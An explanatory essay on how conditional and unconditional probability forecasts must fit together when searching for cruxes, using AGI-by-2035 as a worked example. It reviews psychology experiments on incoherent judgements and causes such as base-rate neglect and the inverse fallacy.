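# When conditional and unconditional forecasts do not fit together: incoherent probabilities in the search for cruxes

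## The probabilities a crux analysis asks for and how they must fit together

A crux is a question whose answer would change what a person believes about some larger question. Suppose two people disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI system that can do almost all the intellectual work people do) will exist by 2035. One expects AGI mainly because she thinks developers will keep using more and more computing power, and the other thinks that growth is about to stall. They could then look into whether the growth will continue, which is a nearer and more definite question than whether AGI will exist by 2035.

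Crux analysis uses probabilities to look for cruxes. The analyst asks people for an unconditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome given everything they know now. The analyst also asks for conditional forecasts, which are the probabilities of the same outcome if some earlier event happens and if it does not. An event that could plausibly go either way and would change the forecast a lot is a good candidate for a crux.

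Once a person has given some of these numbers, the rules of probability limit what the rest can be, but people who answer the questions one at a time often go outside those limits. An analyst who puts such answers into a formula can label a question a crux when nobody's belief depends on it.

### Why analysts use conditional forecasts

The larger question usually resolves too late to help anyone. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three highly skilled generalist forecasters about what they call the "ultimate question", whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They therefore asked which earlier events would change the interviewees' estimates of that risk. Similarly, they note that the average global temperature in 2040 would not settle how many people climate change will kill or displace by 2100, but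 anyone forecasting that number would want to know it. The earlier event can be a useful sign of which way things are going even if it does not cause the later one.

If two people have answered the same conditional questions, an analyst can see whether they disagree about how likely the earlier event is or about how much it affects the later one. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, argues that domain experts often know more than skilled forecasters but are worse at putting numbers to what they know, and that conditional questions can draw this knowledge out. The claim is plausible but not established, since the trial Molly describes was a single conference session.

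### The four probabilities

Call the ultimate question U and the candidate crux C, with not-C meaning that C does not happen. Let U be the arrival of AGI by 2035. Let C be that training compute, the computing power developers use to train the largest AI models, keeps growing at its current pace through 2028. An invented forecaster, Ana, answers four questions:

- How likely is AGI by 2035? This is P(U), and Ana says 20%.
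- How likely is compute to keep growing at its current pace through 2028? This is P(C), and she says 40%.
- If it does, how likely is AGI by 2035? This is P(U|C), where the upright bar means "given". She says 35%.
- If it does not, how likely is AGI by 2035? This is P(U|not-C), and she says 30%.

None of these probabilities looks odd by itself. We can check whether they fit together by picturing 100 futures that Ana considers equally likely. Compute keeps growing in 40 of them, because her P(C) is 40%, and AGI arrives in 35% of those 40, or 14. Compute does not keep pace in the other 60, and AGI arrives in 30% of those, or 18. Each future belongs to exactly one of the two groups, so AGI arrives in 14 + 18 = 32 of the 100 futures, but Ana's unconditional probability of AGI is 20%.

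Written generally, the count is the law of total probability:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not-C) × P(U|not-C)

For Ana, the right-hand side is 0.40 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.32. This 32% is her recombined probability, the P(U) that follows from her other three answers. Her coherence gap is her stated P(U) minus her recombined probability, or 20 − 32 = −12 percentage points.

The usual argument that a gap like this is a real fault, and not just untidiness, uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the laws of probability as coherence constraints on rational degrees of belief, and connects them with "Dutch book" arguments. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person thinks are fair individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Based on her answers, Ana should be willing to accept $20 for a ticket that pays the buyer $100 if AGI arrives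 by 2035. She should also be willing to buy two tickets, one for $14 that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then and compute has kept growing, and one for $18 that pays $100 if AGI arrives by then and compute has not. If AGI arrives by 2035, she pays out $100 and collects $100 on one of the tickets she bought. If it doesn't, no ticket pays. Either way, she has spent $32 and taken in $20, so she loses $12, which is her coherence gap.

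### The unconditional forecast lies between the two conditional ones

The right-hand side of the law is an average of P(U|C) and P(U|not-C), weighted by P(C) and P(not-C). Ana's conditionals are 35% and 30%, so her P(U) must be between 30% and 35%. She gave 20%, and no value of P(C) would make her answers consistent. She has to change P(U) or at least one of the conditionals.

So if learning C would raise a forecast, learning not-C must lower it. If C has no bearing on U, both conditionals equal P(U). Ana breaks this rule, though the mistake is easy to miss on a form. She would raise her forecast by 15 points if she learned that compute had kept growing, and by 10 points if she learned that it had not. She already knows that one or the other will happen, so she has no reason to wait for the news before raising her forecast.

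In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the error with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good life, reasoning that witches pretend to be virtuous. If a wicked life counts towards guilt, a good life has to count against it.

The rise and the fall need not be the same size. What has to balance is each shift multiplied by its probability:

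P(C) × [P(U|C) − P(U)] = P(not-C) × [P(U) − P(U|not-C)]

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who is unsure whether the chance of success in a series of trials is exactly one half or some unknown value, and who starts by giving the two hypotheses equal probability. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the unknown-value hypothesis from 50% to about 84%. Another success, which the analyst now thinks is about 80% likely, would raise it to about 90%, and a failure, about 20% likely, would lower it to about 60%. Weighted by their probabilities, the 6-point rise and the 24-point fall cancel out, so the analyst's expected future probability is the same as the current 84%.

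The same balance appears in an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. A person puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. A certain event, which is 20% likely, would lower that estimate to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The fall is 18.8 points and the rise is 4.7, but the rise is four times as likely, so the four probabilities fit together.

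When the shifts do not balance, Metodiev and colleagues conclude that the original beliefs were faulty or incomplete, since merely thinking about what one might learn adds no information. That is right for an ideal reasoner who has already worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. Real people have not, and thinking about C may lead them to consider something important for the first time. Molly describes an expert who starts with a P(U) of about 10%, thinks about a related event, and gets 13% on recombining the answers. Molly takes the extra three points as progress, a sign that the event helped the expert clarify a vague first guess. This is a fair reading of some gaps, but only if the expert looks at the 13% and accepts it, because the gap alone doesn't show which of the four answers is wrong.

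### The chance of both events cannot exceed the chance of one

The futures in which compute keeps growing and AGI arrives are among the futures in which AGI arrives, so P(C) × P(U|C) can never be larger than P(U). If Ana had said 60% for P(U|C), she would have been forecasting AGI in 24 of the 40 futures with continued growth but in only 20 of all 100, which is impossible.

Dividing both sides of the rule by P(C) shows that P(U|C) can be at most P(U) ÷ P(C), which is 50% given Ana's other answers. This limit matters most for people who start with very low probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues describe someone whose P(U) is one in a million. He can give at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that would raise it to 0.1%.

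This rule is weaker than the full law, and Ana's answers pass it. Her 14 futures with both continued growth and AGI are fewer than 20, and so are her 18 futures with AGI but without that growth. Her answers break the full law because the two groups add up to 32 futures, not 20. McCaslin and colleagues, who did not ask their respondents for P(U|not-C), used the weaker rule as their check. It allows a wide range of answers. Given Ana's P(C) and P(U|C), AGI must arrive in at least 14 futures and fail to arrive in at least 26 (the 40 with continued growth, less those 14), so any P(U) from 14% to 74% would be possible.

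An analyst who has not asked for the fourth answer can still calculate one. This implied conditional is whatever value of P(U|not-C) makes the law hold:

P(U|not-C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)] ÷ P(not-C)

For Ana, the implied conditional is (20 − 14) ÷ 60, or 10%. The four numbers now fit because the analyst calculated this one from the other three, but Ana's own answer was 30%. Compute growth changes her forecast by 5 points on her stated conditionals (35 against 30), but by 25 points with the implied one (35 against 10). The calculation assigns the whole 12-point gap to the 60 futures without continued growth, which lowers that conditional by 12 ÷ 60, or 20 points. As a result, a question that Ana treats as nearly irrelevant looks like a strong crux.

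Her 30% may have been careless, and 10% may be closer to what she would say after more thought. But the careless answer may instead have been her 20%, so someone has to ask her.

### Coherent answers can still be wrong

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses the standard definition, under which a list of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution yields all of them. In terms of the count above, this means someone could draw up one set of imagined futures that matches every answer. The definition does not refer to the real world, so a person can be coherent whether they give AGI by 2035 a probability of 1% or 90%.

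Accuracy, meaning how close the forecasts come to what happens, is loosely linked to coherence. A proper scoring rule marks forecasts in a way that gives people no reason to report any probability other than the one they hold. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that under such a rule, for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better however events turn out.

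Ana's answers show what this does and does not guarantee. She gave a probability of 20% to AGI, 14% to AGI with continued compute growth, and 18% to AGI without it. In contrast, 24%, 10% and 14% fit together because the last two add up to the first. Each set's squared-error score is the sum of the squared differences between its three forecasts and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

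| What happens | Ana's answers | The coherent set |
|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2035 | 0.092 | 0.087 |
| AGI, with continued growth | 1.412 | 1.407 |
| AGI, without continued growth | 1.332 | 1.327 |

The coherent set scores better in every case, but only by about 0.005. Not every coherent set does better in every case. If Ana kept her conditionals and raised P(U) to the recombined 32%, her probabilities would also be coherent, but if AGI did not arrive she would score 0.154, clearly worse than with her original answers.

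A forecaster is well calibrated if, over a long record, the things she calls 20% likely happen about one time in five and the things she calls 70% likely happen about seven times in ten. Ana could have an excellent record on ordinary questions and still give four answers here that do not fit together. An analyst cannot judge her calibration from one set of answers, and cannot judge her accuracy on U until AGI arrives or 2035 has passed. Compute will either keep its pace through 2028 or it won't, so one of her two conditionals will never be tested. But the analyst can check whether her answers are coherent as soon as she gives them.

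Two people can each be coherent and still disagree. Alongside the person at 25%, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a sceptic at 1%, whose forecast would rise to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. The sceptic's numbers also fit together, to within rounding, though the two people's forecasts are 24 percentage points apart.

### Why a group's medians may not fit

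Studies often report the median answer to each question, the middle one when the answers stand in order. Medians can break the law of total probability even when every member of the group obeys it. Take three more invented forecasters:

| | Compute keeps growing | AGI if it does | AGI if it does not | AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 10% | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| Carla | 50% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
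| Dev | 90% | 60% | 10% | 55% |
| Median | 50% | 60% | 10% | 17% |

Each person's probabilities fit together, but the probabilities in the median row do not. The median row's conditional forecasts give an overall probability of 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 35%, while the median P(U) is 17%. They disagree because the median row combines different people's answers. Its probability for compute growth is Carla's, its forecast for AGI given that growth is Dev's, and its overall forecast is Ben's.

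*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* states that simple averages of event probabilities are coherent whenever the individual judges are. The result does not cover averages of conditional forecasts, because each conditional forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities. The three forecasters' average probability that AGI arrives and growth continues is 24%, and their average probability that AGI arrives and growth does not continue is 5%. These add up to their average P(U) of 29%. If the analyst averages the conditionals instead, the recombined figure is nearly 32%.

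McCaslin and colleagues had a similar problem when they drew a diagram of how their experts would update. The experts had answered different sets of questions, so the researchers calculated the group's conditional forecasts by multiplying its average P(U), 17%, by the average factor by which each event changed people's forecasts. They warn that the numbers in the diagram do not reproduce their scores for how informative each question was, because they had calculated those scores for each person before averaging. An analyst who wants to know whether people's answers fit together also has to check each person separately, because whether the group's medians fit does not show whether each individual's answers do.

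## How far people's conditional and unconditional probabilities disagree in experiments

To find out how common answers like Ana's are, researchers have to ask people for several linked probabilities and check whether they are consistent with each other. Psychologists have done this with shapes on a screen, where they know the right answers, and with forecasts of real events, where nobody knows them yet. In both cases, most people give inconsistent probabilities at least some of the time. The size of the inconsistency researchers find depends a good deal on how they measure it.

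### Estimates of shapes on a screen

A conditional probability is by definition the ratio of two unconditional ones. For example, the chance that a shape is square given that it is red equals the share of all shapes that are red squares divided by the share that are red. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, tested whether the conditional probabilities people state match the ratio of their unconditional ones.

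In the first experiment, 45 Princeton undergraduates looked at sets of 20 triangles, squares and circles in three colours. Each set appeared four times, for one second each time and in a new arrangement, so that nobody could count the shapes. The student then answered one question about it. The same set came back later with a different question, but no student seems to have noticed, so they could not adjust one answer to fit another.

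The table gives the students' average answers, with "red" and "square" standing for whichever colour and shape the questions were about.

| | Red | Red and square | Square if red, as stated | Square if red, by division | Square if red, true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few red shapes | 31% | 19% | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| More red shapes | 58% | 50% | 63% | 93% | 67% |
| Mostly red shapes | 86% | 80% | 82% | 103% | 89% |

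The stated conditionals are close to the truth. Those calculated by division are 21 to 36 percentage points higher, and in the bottom row their average is above 100%, which is impossible for a probability. The pattern held for at least 41 of the 45 students in every row.

Division makes the inconsistency look larger than it is. If we multiply the top row's 31% and 35% instead, they imply that 11% of the shapes are red squares. The students said 19%, a gap of 8 points, and the gaps in the other two rows are about 13 and 9 points. Underestimating the share of red shapes raises the ratio by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it, so Zhao and colleagues also counted how often the ratio exceeded the stated conditional. It did in about 80% of trials, compared with the 50% we would expect if errors in either direction were equally likely.

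The second experiment is nearer to a crux analysis. Another 45 students answered the same questions and also estimated the share of shapes that were red but not square. Every red shape is either a square or not, just as every future with AGI either has continued compute growth or lacks it, so the two parts should add up to the share of red shapes. They added up to more:

| | Red, as stated | Red and square | Red and not square | Sum of the parts | Coherence gap |
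|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few red shapes | 29% | 17% | 23% | 40% | −11 points |
| More red shapes | 59% | 51% | 21% | 72% | −13 points |
| Mostly red shapes | 85% | 78% | 14% | 92% | −7 points |

The true shares of red shapes were 30%, 60% and 90%, so the students were roughly right about the whole and mostly too high on the parts. Ana's gap of −12 points has the same sign and about the same size. In both experiments, half of the questions asked for a percentage of the shapes and half for a probability. The wording changed the answers by only about 2 points on average.

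### Forecasts of real events

For their third experiment, Zhao and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of future events, such as NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. They recruited 557 people online, and each person answered only one question about each pair. For the NASA and Mars pair, each person gave the probability of one of the following: the merger, the merger and a Mars walk, the merger without a Mars walk, or a Mars walk assuming the merger.

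Across all 12 pairs, people gave the single event an average probability of 46%. They gave 43% to that event happening with the other and 42% to it happening without the other. These two probabilities should add up to the 46% for the single event, but they add up to 85%, which is 39 points too high. The sum was too high for every pair.

Since different people gave each number, the experiment doesn't show that any one of them was inconsistent. But averaging can't explain this gap the way it explained the one in the table of Ben, Carla and Dev, because these are simple averages of unconditional probabilities. If the groups were alike, a gap of 39 points is far too large to come from a coherent population. The average answer to the conditional question was 45%, so the average answers to all four kinds of question were nearly the same. People who see all the questions side by side may well do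 better, because they can notice when they have given a part as high a probability as the whole.

In *Naive Probability* (2014), Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird asked each participant all the linked questions. The 43 online participants gave their estimates on a slider from 0% to 100% for 12 pairs of events. In one pair, the first event was that a nuclear weapon would be used in a terrorist attack within a decade, and the second was that terrorist activity would fall substantially over ten years. We call the first event C and the second U. Participants estimated P(C), P(U|C), P(U) and P(C|U), in that order, where P(C|U) is the probability of C assuming U.

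No participant gave a P(U|not-C), so the researchers could not compare a recombined probability with the stated one. They instead counted how often a person's first three answers were impossible, meaning that no P(U|not-C) between 0% and 100% would satisfy the law of total probability. This happened in 24% of trials, and at least once for 42 of the 43 participants.

Whether 24% is a high failure rate depends on how easy the check is to pass. The range of possible answers for P(U) is always as wide as P(not-C). Ana's range runs from 14% to 74%, which is 60 points wide because her P(not-C) is 60%. Someone who answered all three questions with random numbers would therefore fail half the time, about twice as often as the participants did. Someone who thinks C is 5% likely has a 95-point range and will hardly ever fail, however careless the answers are. An analyst who asks three questions about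 an unlikely event and finds nothing impossible in the answers has learned very little about whether the respondent is coherent.

The same problem arises in comparing the result with the other two experiments in *Naive Probability*. In one, 42 people gave the probabilities of two events and of both happening, and their three answers were impossible together in half of the trials. In the other, 41 people gave the probabilities of two events and of at least one happening, and their answers were impossible together in 65% of the trials. Random numbers would fail each of these checks five times out of six, so the comparison doesn't show that people handle conditional questions better.

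The fourth answer allows a stricter test. By Bayes' theorem, P(C|U) has to equal P(C) × P(U|C) ÷ P(U), so the first three answers determine the fourth. The calculated values accounted for only 2% of the variation in the stated ones. Some calculated values were far above 100%, because the result can be very large when P(U) is small. After Khemlani and colleagues capped the answers to remove the impossible cases, the calculation still accounted for only 29% of the variation.

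Before Khemlani and colleagues ran their experiment, a separate panel judged whether the first event in each pair (C) made the second (U) more or less likely. For the pairs in which the panel thought C made U more likely, the participants' average P(U|C) was 39%, lower than their average P(U) of 43%. Khemlani and colleagues suggest that the participants may have disagreed with the panel. Still, an analyst looking for cruxes who had only these averages would report that C counts slightly against U, the opposite of what the panel said when asked directly.

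Impossible answers were also more common, at 28% against 19%, for pairs in which the panel thought the first event made the second less likely. In *Improving the Consistency of Conditional Probability Assessments for Forecasting and Decision Making*, Moskowitz and Sarin (1983) had already found that consistency depends on whether two events are positively or negatively related. They observed frequent violations of consistency in several controlled settings, and fewer when people had a table of joint probabilities.

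### Average gaps hide individual ones

Suppose one forecaster's stated P(U) is 15 points above her recombined probability and another's is 15 points below. Their average gap is zero, but their average absolute gap, which ignores the sign, is 15 points. The absolute gap is the one that matters for a crux analysis, which works with one person's answers at a time.

In *Naive Probability*, the participants' average answers fit together almost perfectly, even though their individual answers hardly predicted each other. P(C) × P(U|C) and P(U) × P(C|U) each give the chance that both events happen, so they have to be equal. The average answers give 43% × 35% for the first and 39% × 39% for the second, and both come to about 15%. The match is partly due to all four averages lying near 40%, which keeps their products close. But anyone who saw only the averages would have no reason to suspect that 42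 of the 43 people had given impossible answers.

Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, argue that we should expect this if people follow probability theory but with random error in each estimate. People's conditional judgements should agree closely with the theory for combinations of estimates in which the errors cancel, and deviate from it when they don't. Their experimental results matched both predictions.

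Random errors that cancel out could not explain the results of the shape experiments, though. The gaps of 7 to 13 points there are averages, so they remain after opposite errors have offset each other. The average absolute gap among those students must have been at least as large.

### Recombined estimates compared with direct ones

When someone's stated P(U) and recombined P(U) differ, decision analysts have often assumed that the recombined one is better. According to Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, these analysts reason that people can judge simple probabilities well enough but make mistakes when combining them, so the analyst should ask for the simple probabilities and do the arithmetic.

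*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students estimated probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions. The students gave some estimates directly, and the researchers calculated others from the students' probabilities conditional on a related event. The calculated estimates were more accurate and changed less when the students took the questionnaire again. The paper attributes the improvement to the calculation, which averages out random errors and moderates answers that are too extreme.

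Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts*, asked 36 students about real events in the near future, such as whether the pound would fall below one dollar in the next two months. The students directly forecast compound events, such as two things both happening, and also gave the unconditional and conditional probabilities needed to calculate the same forecasts. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. The students were generally more coherent when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds.

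These results do not strictly contradict each other, and neither study closely matches a question about AGI. The business students' recombined estimates were for single statements, as in a crux analysis, but they were answering general-knowledge questions, whose answers can be looked up. The 1988 study used real forecasts, but of compound events, and multiplying two probabilities doesn't average out errors as the law of total probability does.

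In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derive an expression for the random error in a recombined estimate in terms of the characteristics of its parts. A rough version using Ana's numbers shows why the benefit of decomposition varies. Suppose each of her answers contains an independent random error, typically of 10 points.

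- The error in P(U|C) counts for 40% of its size, because her P(C) is 40%. That is 4 points.
- The error in P(U|not-C) counts for 60%, or 6 points.
- The error in P(C) is multiplied by the difference between her conditionals, which is only 5 points, so it adds half a point.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which here is about 7 points. Her recombined probability is therefore somewhat more reliable than her direct answer, which has an error of 10 points.

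The advantage can disappear. If Ana thought C was 5% likely, nearly all the weight would fall on P(U|not-C), and the recombined error would be about 9.5 points. If she thought C was 50% likely and her conditionals were 90% and 10%, an error in P(C) would matter far more, and the recombined error would be nearly 11 points. C would be an excellent crux in this second case. So recombining helps most with candidates that hardly affect the forecast, where the analyst has least use for it.

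On the same assumptions, the gap between Ana's stated and recombined probabilities would typically be about 12 points, because both numbers contain errors. Her gap of −12 points could therefore arise without any bias.

All this concerns random error. If Ana puts both conditionals 10 points too high, her recombined probability will also be 10 points too high, and averaging will not remove the error. Wright and colleagues warn that recombination magnifies systematic errors in the parts. That is fair for sums of joint probabilities, where the errors add up if both parts are too high. It is too strong for the law of total probability, because an error shared by both conditionals stays the same size in the result.

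Calculating a conditional from the other answers is riskier than calculating P(U). In the first shape experiment, the stated conditionals were off by about 10 points on average, and those calculated by division were off by 20 to 43. The implied P(U|not-C) is also calculated by division. With errors of 10 points in the other three answers, Ana's implied conditional of 10% would have a typical error of about 18 points, almost twice what we would expect if the analyst had asked her for it directly.

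### Superforecasters on textbook problems

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. People with a record of good forecasts might be coherent enough not to need checking. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) compared superforecasters with regular forecasters and with undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. The superforecasters were the top 2% of participants in each year of a series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the regular forecasters came from the same tournaments.

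One of their two surveys contained five problems requiring Bayes' theorem. In the best known, 1% of women aged 40 who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and for 9.6% of women without it. The question is how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The law of total probability gives the share of all women who test positive, 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096, or about 10.3%. Women with cancer account for 0.8 percentage points of that, so the answer is 0.8/10.3, or about 8%.

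The table shows how many in each group came within one percentage point of the right answer. The group sizes were 67, 90 and 186.

| Problem | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Ball drawn from one of two urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Cookie drawn from one of two jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
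| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |

The superforecasters did clearly better on every problem, but most of them were wrong on three of the five. Those who were wrong were about as far off as the people in the other groups who were wrong. On the mammogram problem they missed by 44 points on average, against 52 for the regular forecasters and 47 for the undergraduates who got it wrong. Mellers and colleagues conclude that more of the superforecasters knew or applied Bayes' theorem, and that those who didn't had no better intuition than the other groups. The regular forecasters had received no training in probabilistic reasoning and had worked alone instead of in teams, so differences in experience may explain part of the result.

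The other survey gave 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates three tasks about choosing evidence. In one, participants had to work out which of two teams had sent a coded message, and could look at two of four logs. Each log gave the frequency of one feature of the message in one team's past traffic. The useful choice was to look up the same feature for both teams. Only 41% of the superforecasters did this, compared with 36% of the regular forecasters and 32% of the undergraduates. A person picking at random would do it a third of the time. The superforecasters did better on two medical problems. On one, 77% chose the more informative of two tests, compared with 63% and 54% in the other groups. On the other, 71% turned down a test that could not change the treatment, compared with 63% and 38%.

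All of these tasks involve conditional probabilities, but only the five Bayesian problems required anyone to calculate one. The superforecasters did not state conditional forecasts of their own in any of them. The problems supply every number and have a single right answer, so they test whether someone can combine probabilities correctly. A person could solve them all and still write down four numbers that don't fit together when asked about AGI on four separate lines of a form.

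### How far the results carry over to AGI

The two sets of real forecasts are the closest evidence to forecasts about AGI, but they are similar only in some ways. The Mars question had a horizon of about 40 years, longer than most questions about when AGI will arrive, and like AGI it concerned something that had never happened. But the participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of the subjects. In *Naive Probability* they spent about 10 seconds on each answer, and nobody asked them to review their answers. An expert who spends an hour on a handful of questions should make fewer careless mistakes, though the experiments don't show how many fewer.

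Wright and colleagues found only a few studies of whether experts' probabilities are coherent, and the results were mixed. In one, physicians misunderstood how the probability of cancer relates to the probability of a positive test. In another, self-rated experts on snooker were more coherent than self-rated novices about the chance that at least one of two events would happen. Wright and colleagues think that good probability judgements come from regular feedback on how earlier forecasts turned out. People who study AI get little such feedback. Wright and colleagues argue that coherence is the only standard an analyst can enforce for forecasts of events in the far future.

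The experiments are least informative about very small probabilities. In the third experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the average answers ran from 19% to 74%. Many people's forecasts for AGI by a given date fall in that range, so gaps of around 10 points would not be surprising there. Forecasts of human extinction are often far lower. Suppose someone puts extinction at 1%, a warning sign at 10%, and extinction at 5% if the sign appears and 1% if it doesn't. Her recombined probability is 1.4%. The gap of 0.4 percentage points would be too small to notice among the gaps in these experiments, but her other answers imply a risk 40% higher than the one she stated.

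## Why the answers fail to fit: base-rate neglect and other causes

People give probabilities that do not fit together for several reasons. They may forget how unlikely the outcome was to begin with, or find a scenario more believable once they have pictured it. They may answer a different question from the one the analyst asked. Or they may hold consistent beliefs but report them with random error. The cause matters to an analyst because some of these mistakes make a weak candidate look like a strong crux, and another can reverse the direction of a real effect even though the probabilities still fit together.

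### Forgetting how unlikely the outcome was

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common or likely something was before the new information. Another invented forecaster, Erik, thinks AGI by 2035 is only 2% likely. The candidate crux C is that a leading AI company announces by the end of 2028 that AI systems do most of its research. Erik thinks this announcement is 80% likely if AGI arrives by 2035, which is P(C|U). He thinks it is 16% likely if AGI does not arrive by then, which is P(C|not-U), because companies sometimes exaggerate.

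In 1,000 imagined futures, AGI arrives in 20, and the announcement comes in 16 of those 20. The announcement also comes in 16% of the other 980, or about 157. That makes 173 futures with an announcement, so Erik's P(C) should be about 17%. AGI arrives in 16 of those 173, so his P(U|C) should be about 9%.

If the analyst asks for P(U|C), Erik might say about 80%, because the announcement is what he would expect to see on the way to AGI and he doesn't think of the 157 futures in which it is a false alarm. But 80% of 173 is 138, so his P(U) would have to be at least 14%, about seven times what he said. With the P(U) he gave, P(U|not-C) would be −14%, which is impossible. An analyst who did not check would think the announcement could raise Erik's forecast by 78 percentage points, when his own beliefs imply a rise of 7.

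Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, attributed this mistake to representativeness, the habit of judging how likely an outcome is by how well it matches the evidence. They told 85 people that a panel of psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the numbers were reversed. Everyone then read the same five descriptions and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One described Jack, who has no interest in politics and likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

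The number of engineers should have made a large difference. By Bayes' theorem, if a description justifies a 50% probability that the man is an engineer when there are 30 engineers, it justifies about 84% when there are 70. The average answers were 50% and 55%. One description, of a capable and well-liked man called Dick, contained no clue to his profession, so the right answers were 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both groups. When Kahneman and Tversky asked about a man with no description, people correctly said 30% and 70%, so they knew how to use the base rate but ignored it when given an uninformative description.

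People neglect base rates even when they distrust the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 psychology graduate students a personality sketch of Tom W., an orderly and unsociable student. More than 95% of them thought he was more likely to be studying computer science than humanities or education, although other participants estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. Yet the psychology students thought predictions from the type of personality test behind the sketch would be right only 23% of the time. A forecaster could likewise think that company announcements are a poor guide to AGI and still give a high P(U|C) when asked to suppose that a company has made one.

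These experiments do not show that people always ignore base rates, since the difference between 50% and 55% was small but statistically reliable. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) also describes older research that found the opposite error. People gave strong evidence too little weight, so the probabilities they revised after seeing more data stayed too far from 0% and 100%. The problem about engineers and lawyers also gave people an exact base rate, separate from the evidence, which an AGI forecaster does not have. Her P(U) already includes most of what she knows, and she may have worked it out by thinking about events like C.

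If Erik did ignore his 2% entirely, both of his conditionals would be wrong. He would be reasoning as if AGI were as likely as not, so his forecast would be 80 ÷ (80 + 16), or 83%, if the announcement comes and 20 ÷ (20 + 84), or 19%, if it does not. Both are far above his P(U), so his coherence gap would be negative. Someone who thought AGI was 98% likely could make the same mistake and give the same two conditionals, both below her P(U), even though her overall forecast is 96 points higher than Erik's.

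### Answering the question backwards

Erik's 80% might have a simpler explanation. His P(C|U) is also 80%, so he may have estimated how likely the announcement is given AGI instead of how likely AGI is given the announcement. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy.

*Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews evidence that people give the same answer to "if the test is positive, is the disease present?" and "if the disease is present, is the test positive?" It notes that this happens even when the disease is as likely to be present as absent. Ignoring a base rate of 50% causes no error, so base-rate neglect cannot be the cause in that case. The paper also notes that whether people confuse the two conditional probabilities depends on the question. For example, people know that a murdered person is certainly dead, but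 they don't conclude that a dead person was certainly murdered.

Evidence with no bearing on the outcome would distinguish the two mistakes. Suppose Erik thought the announcement was 80% likely whether or not AGI was coming. He should then stay at 2% after hearing it. If he neglected the base rate, he would say 50%, as people did for Dick. If he mistook the probability of the announcement given AGI for the probability of AGI given the announcement, he would say 80%.

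Inversion also affects the sum of the two conditionals. Given AGI, the announcement either comes or does not, so P(C|U) and P(not-C|U) add up to 100%. Someone who inverts both questions will therefore give conditionals that add up to 100%. Erik's are 80% and 20%, whereas his correct conditionals are about 9% and 0.5%. One such pair could be a coincidence, but an analyst who sees this for one candidate after another has good reason to ask how the person understood the question.

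People may make this mistake in disputes about AGI because they often think about what AGI would require. A forecaster may be nearly certain that AGI would need many more data centres than exist now. That makes P(C|U) high, but P(U|C) could still be low, because companies could build the data centres without getting AGI.

### Picturing a scenario makes it easier to believe

To answer a conditional question, a forecaster has to imagine that C has happened. This may bring to mind ways U could happen that she did not think of when the analyst asked for P(U).

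Experiments on other kinds of judgement show that details can have this effect. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) describes one in which people estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel end in "ing", and how many have "n" as their sixth letter. They gave a higher number for the words ending in "ing", which can't be right because all of those words have "n" as their sixth letter. But words ending in "ing" are easier to think of.

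Busemeyer and colleagues give an example closer to a crux analysis. People think death by homicide is less likely than death by homicide "from an acquaintance" or "from a stranger", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. A crux analysis similarly divides the futures with AGI into C and not-C.

This could explain Ana's answers. She thinks of larger models when she supposes that compute keeps growing, and of researchers forced to find more efficient methods when she supposes that it does not. Each is a route to AGI, so both of her conditional probabilities are above the 20% she gave before thinking about either. She may have overlooked routes that deserve some weight when she gave the 20%, or she may now be giving too much weight to two plausible stories.

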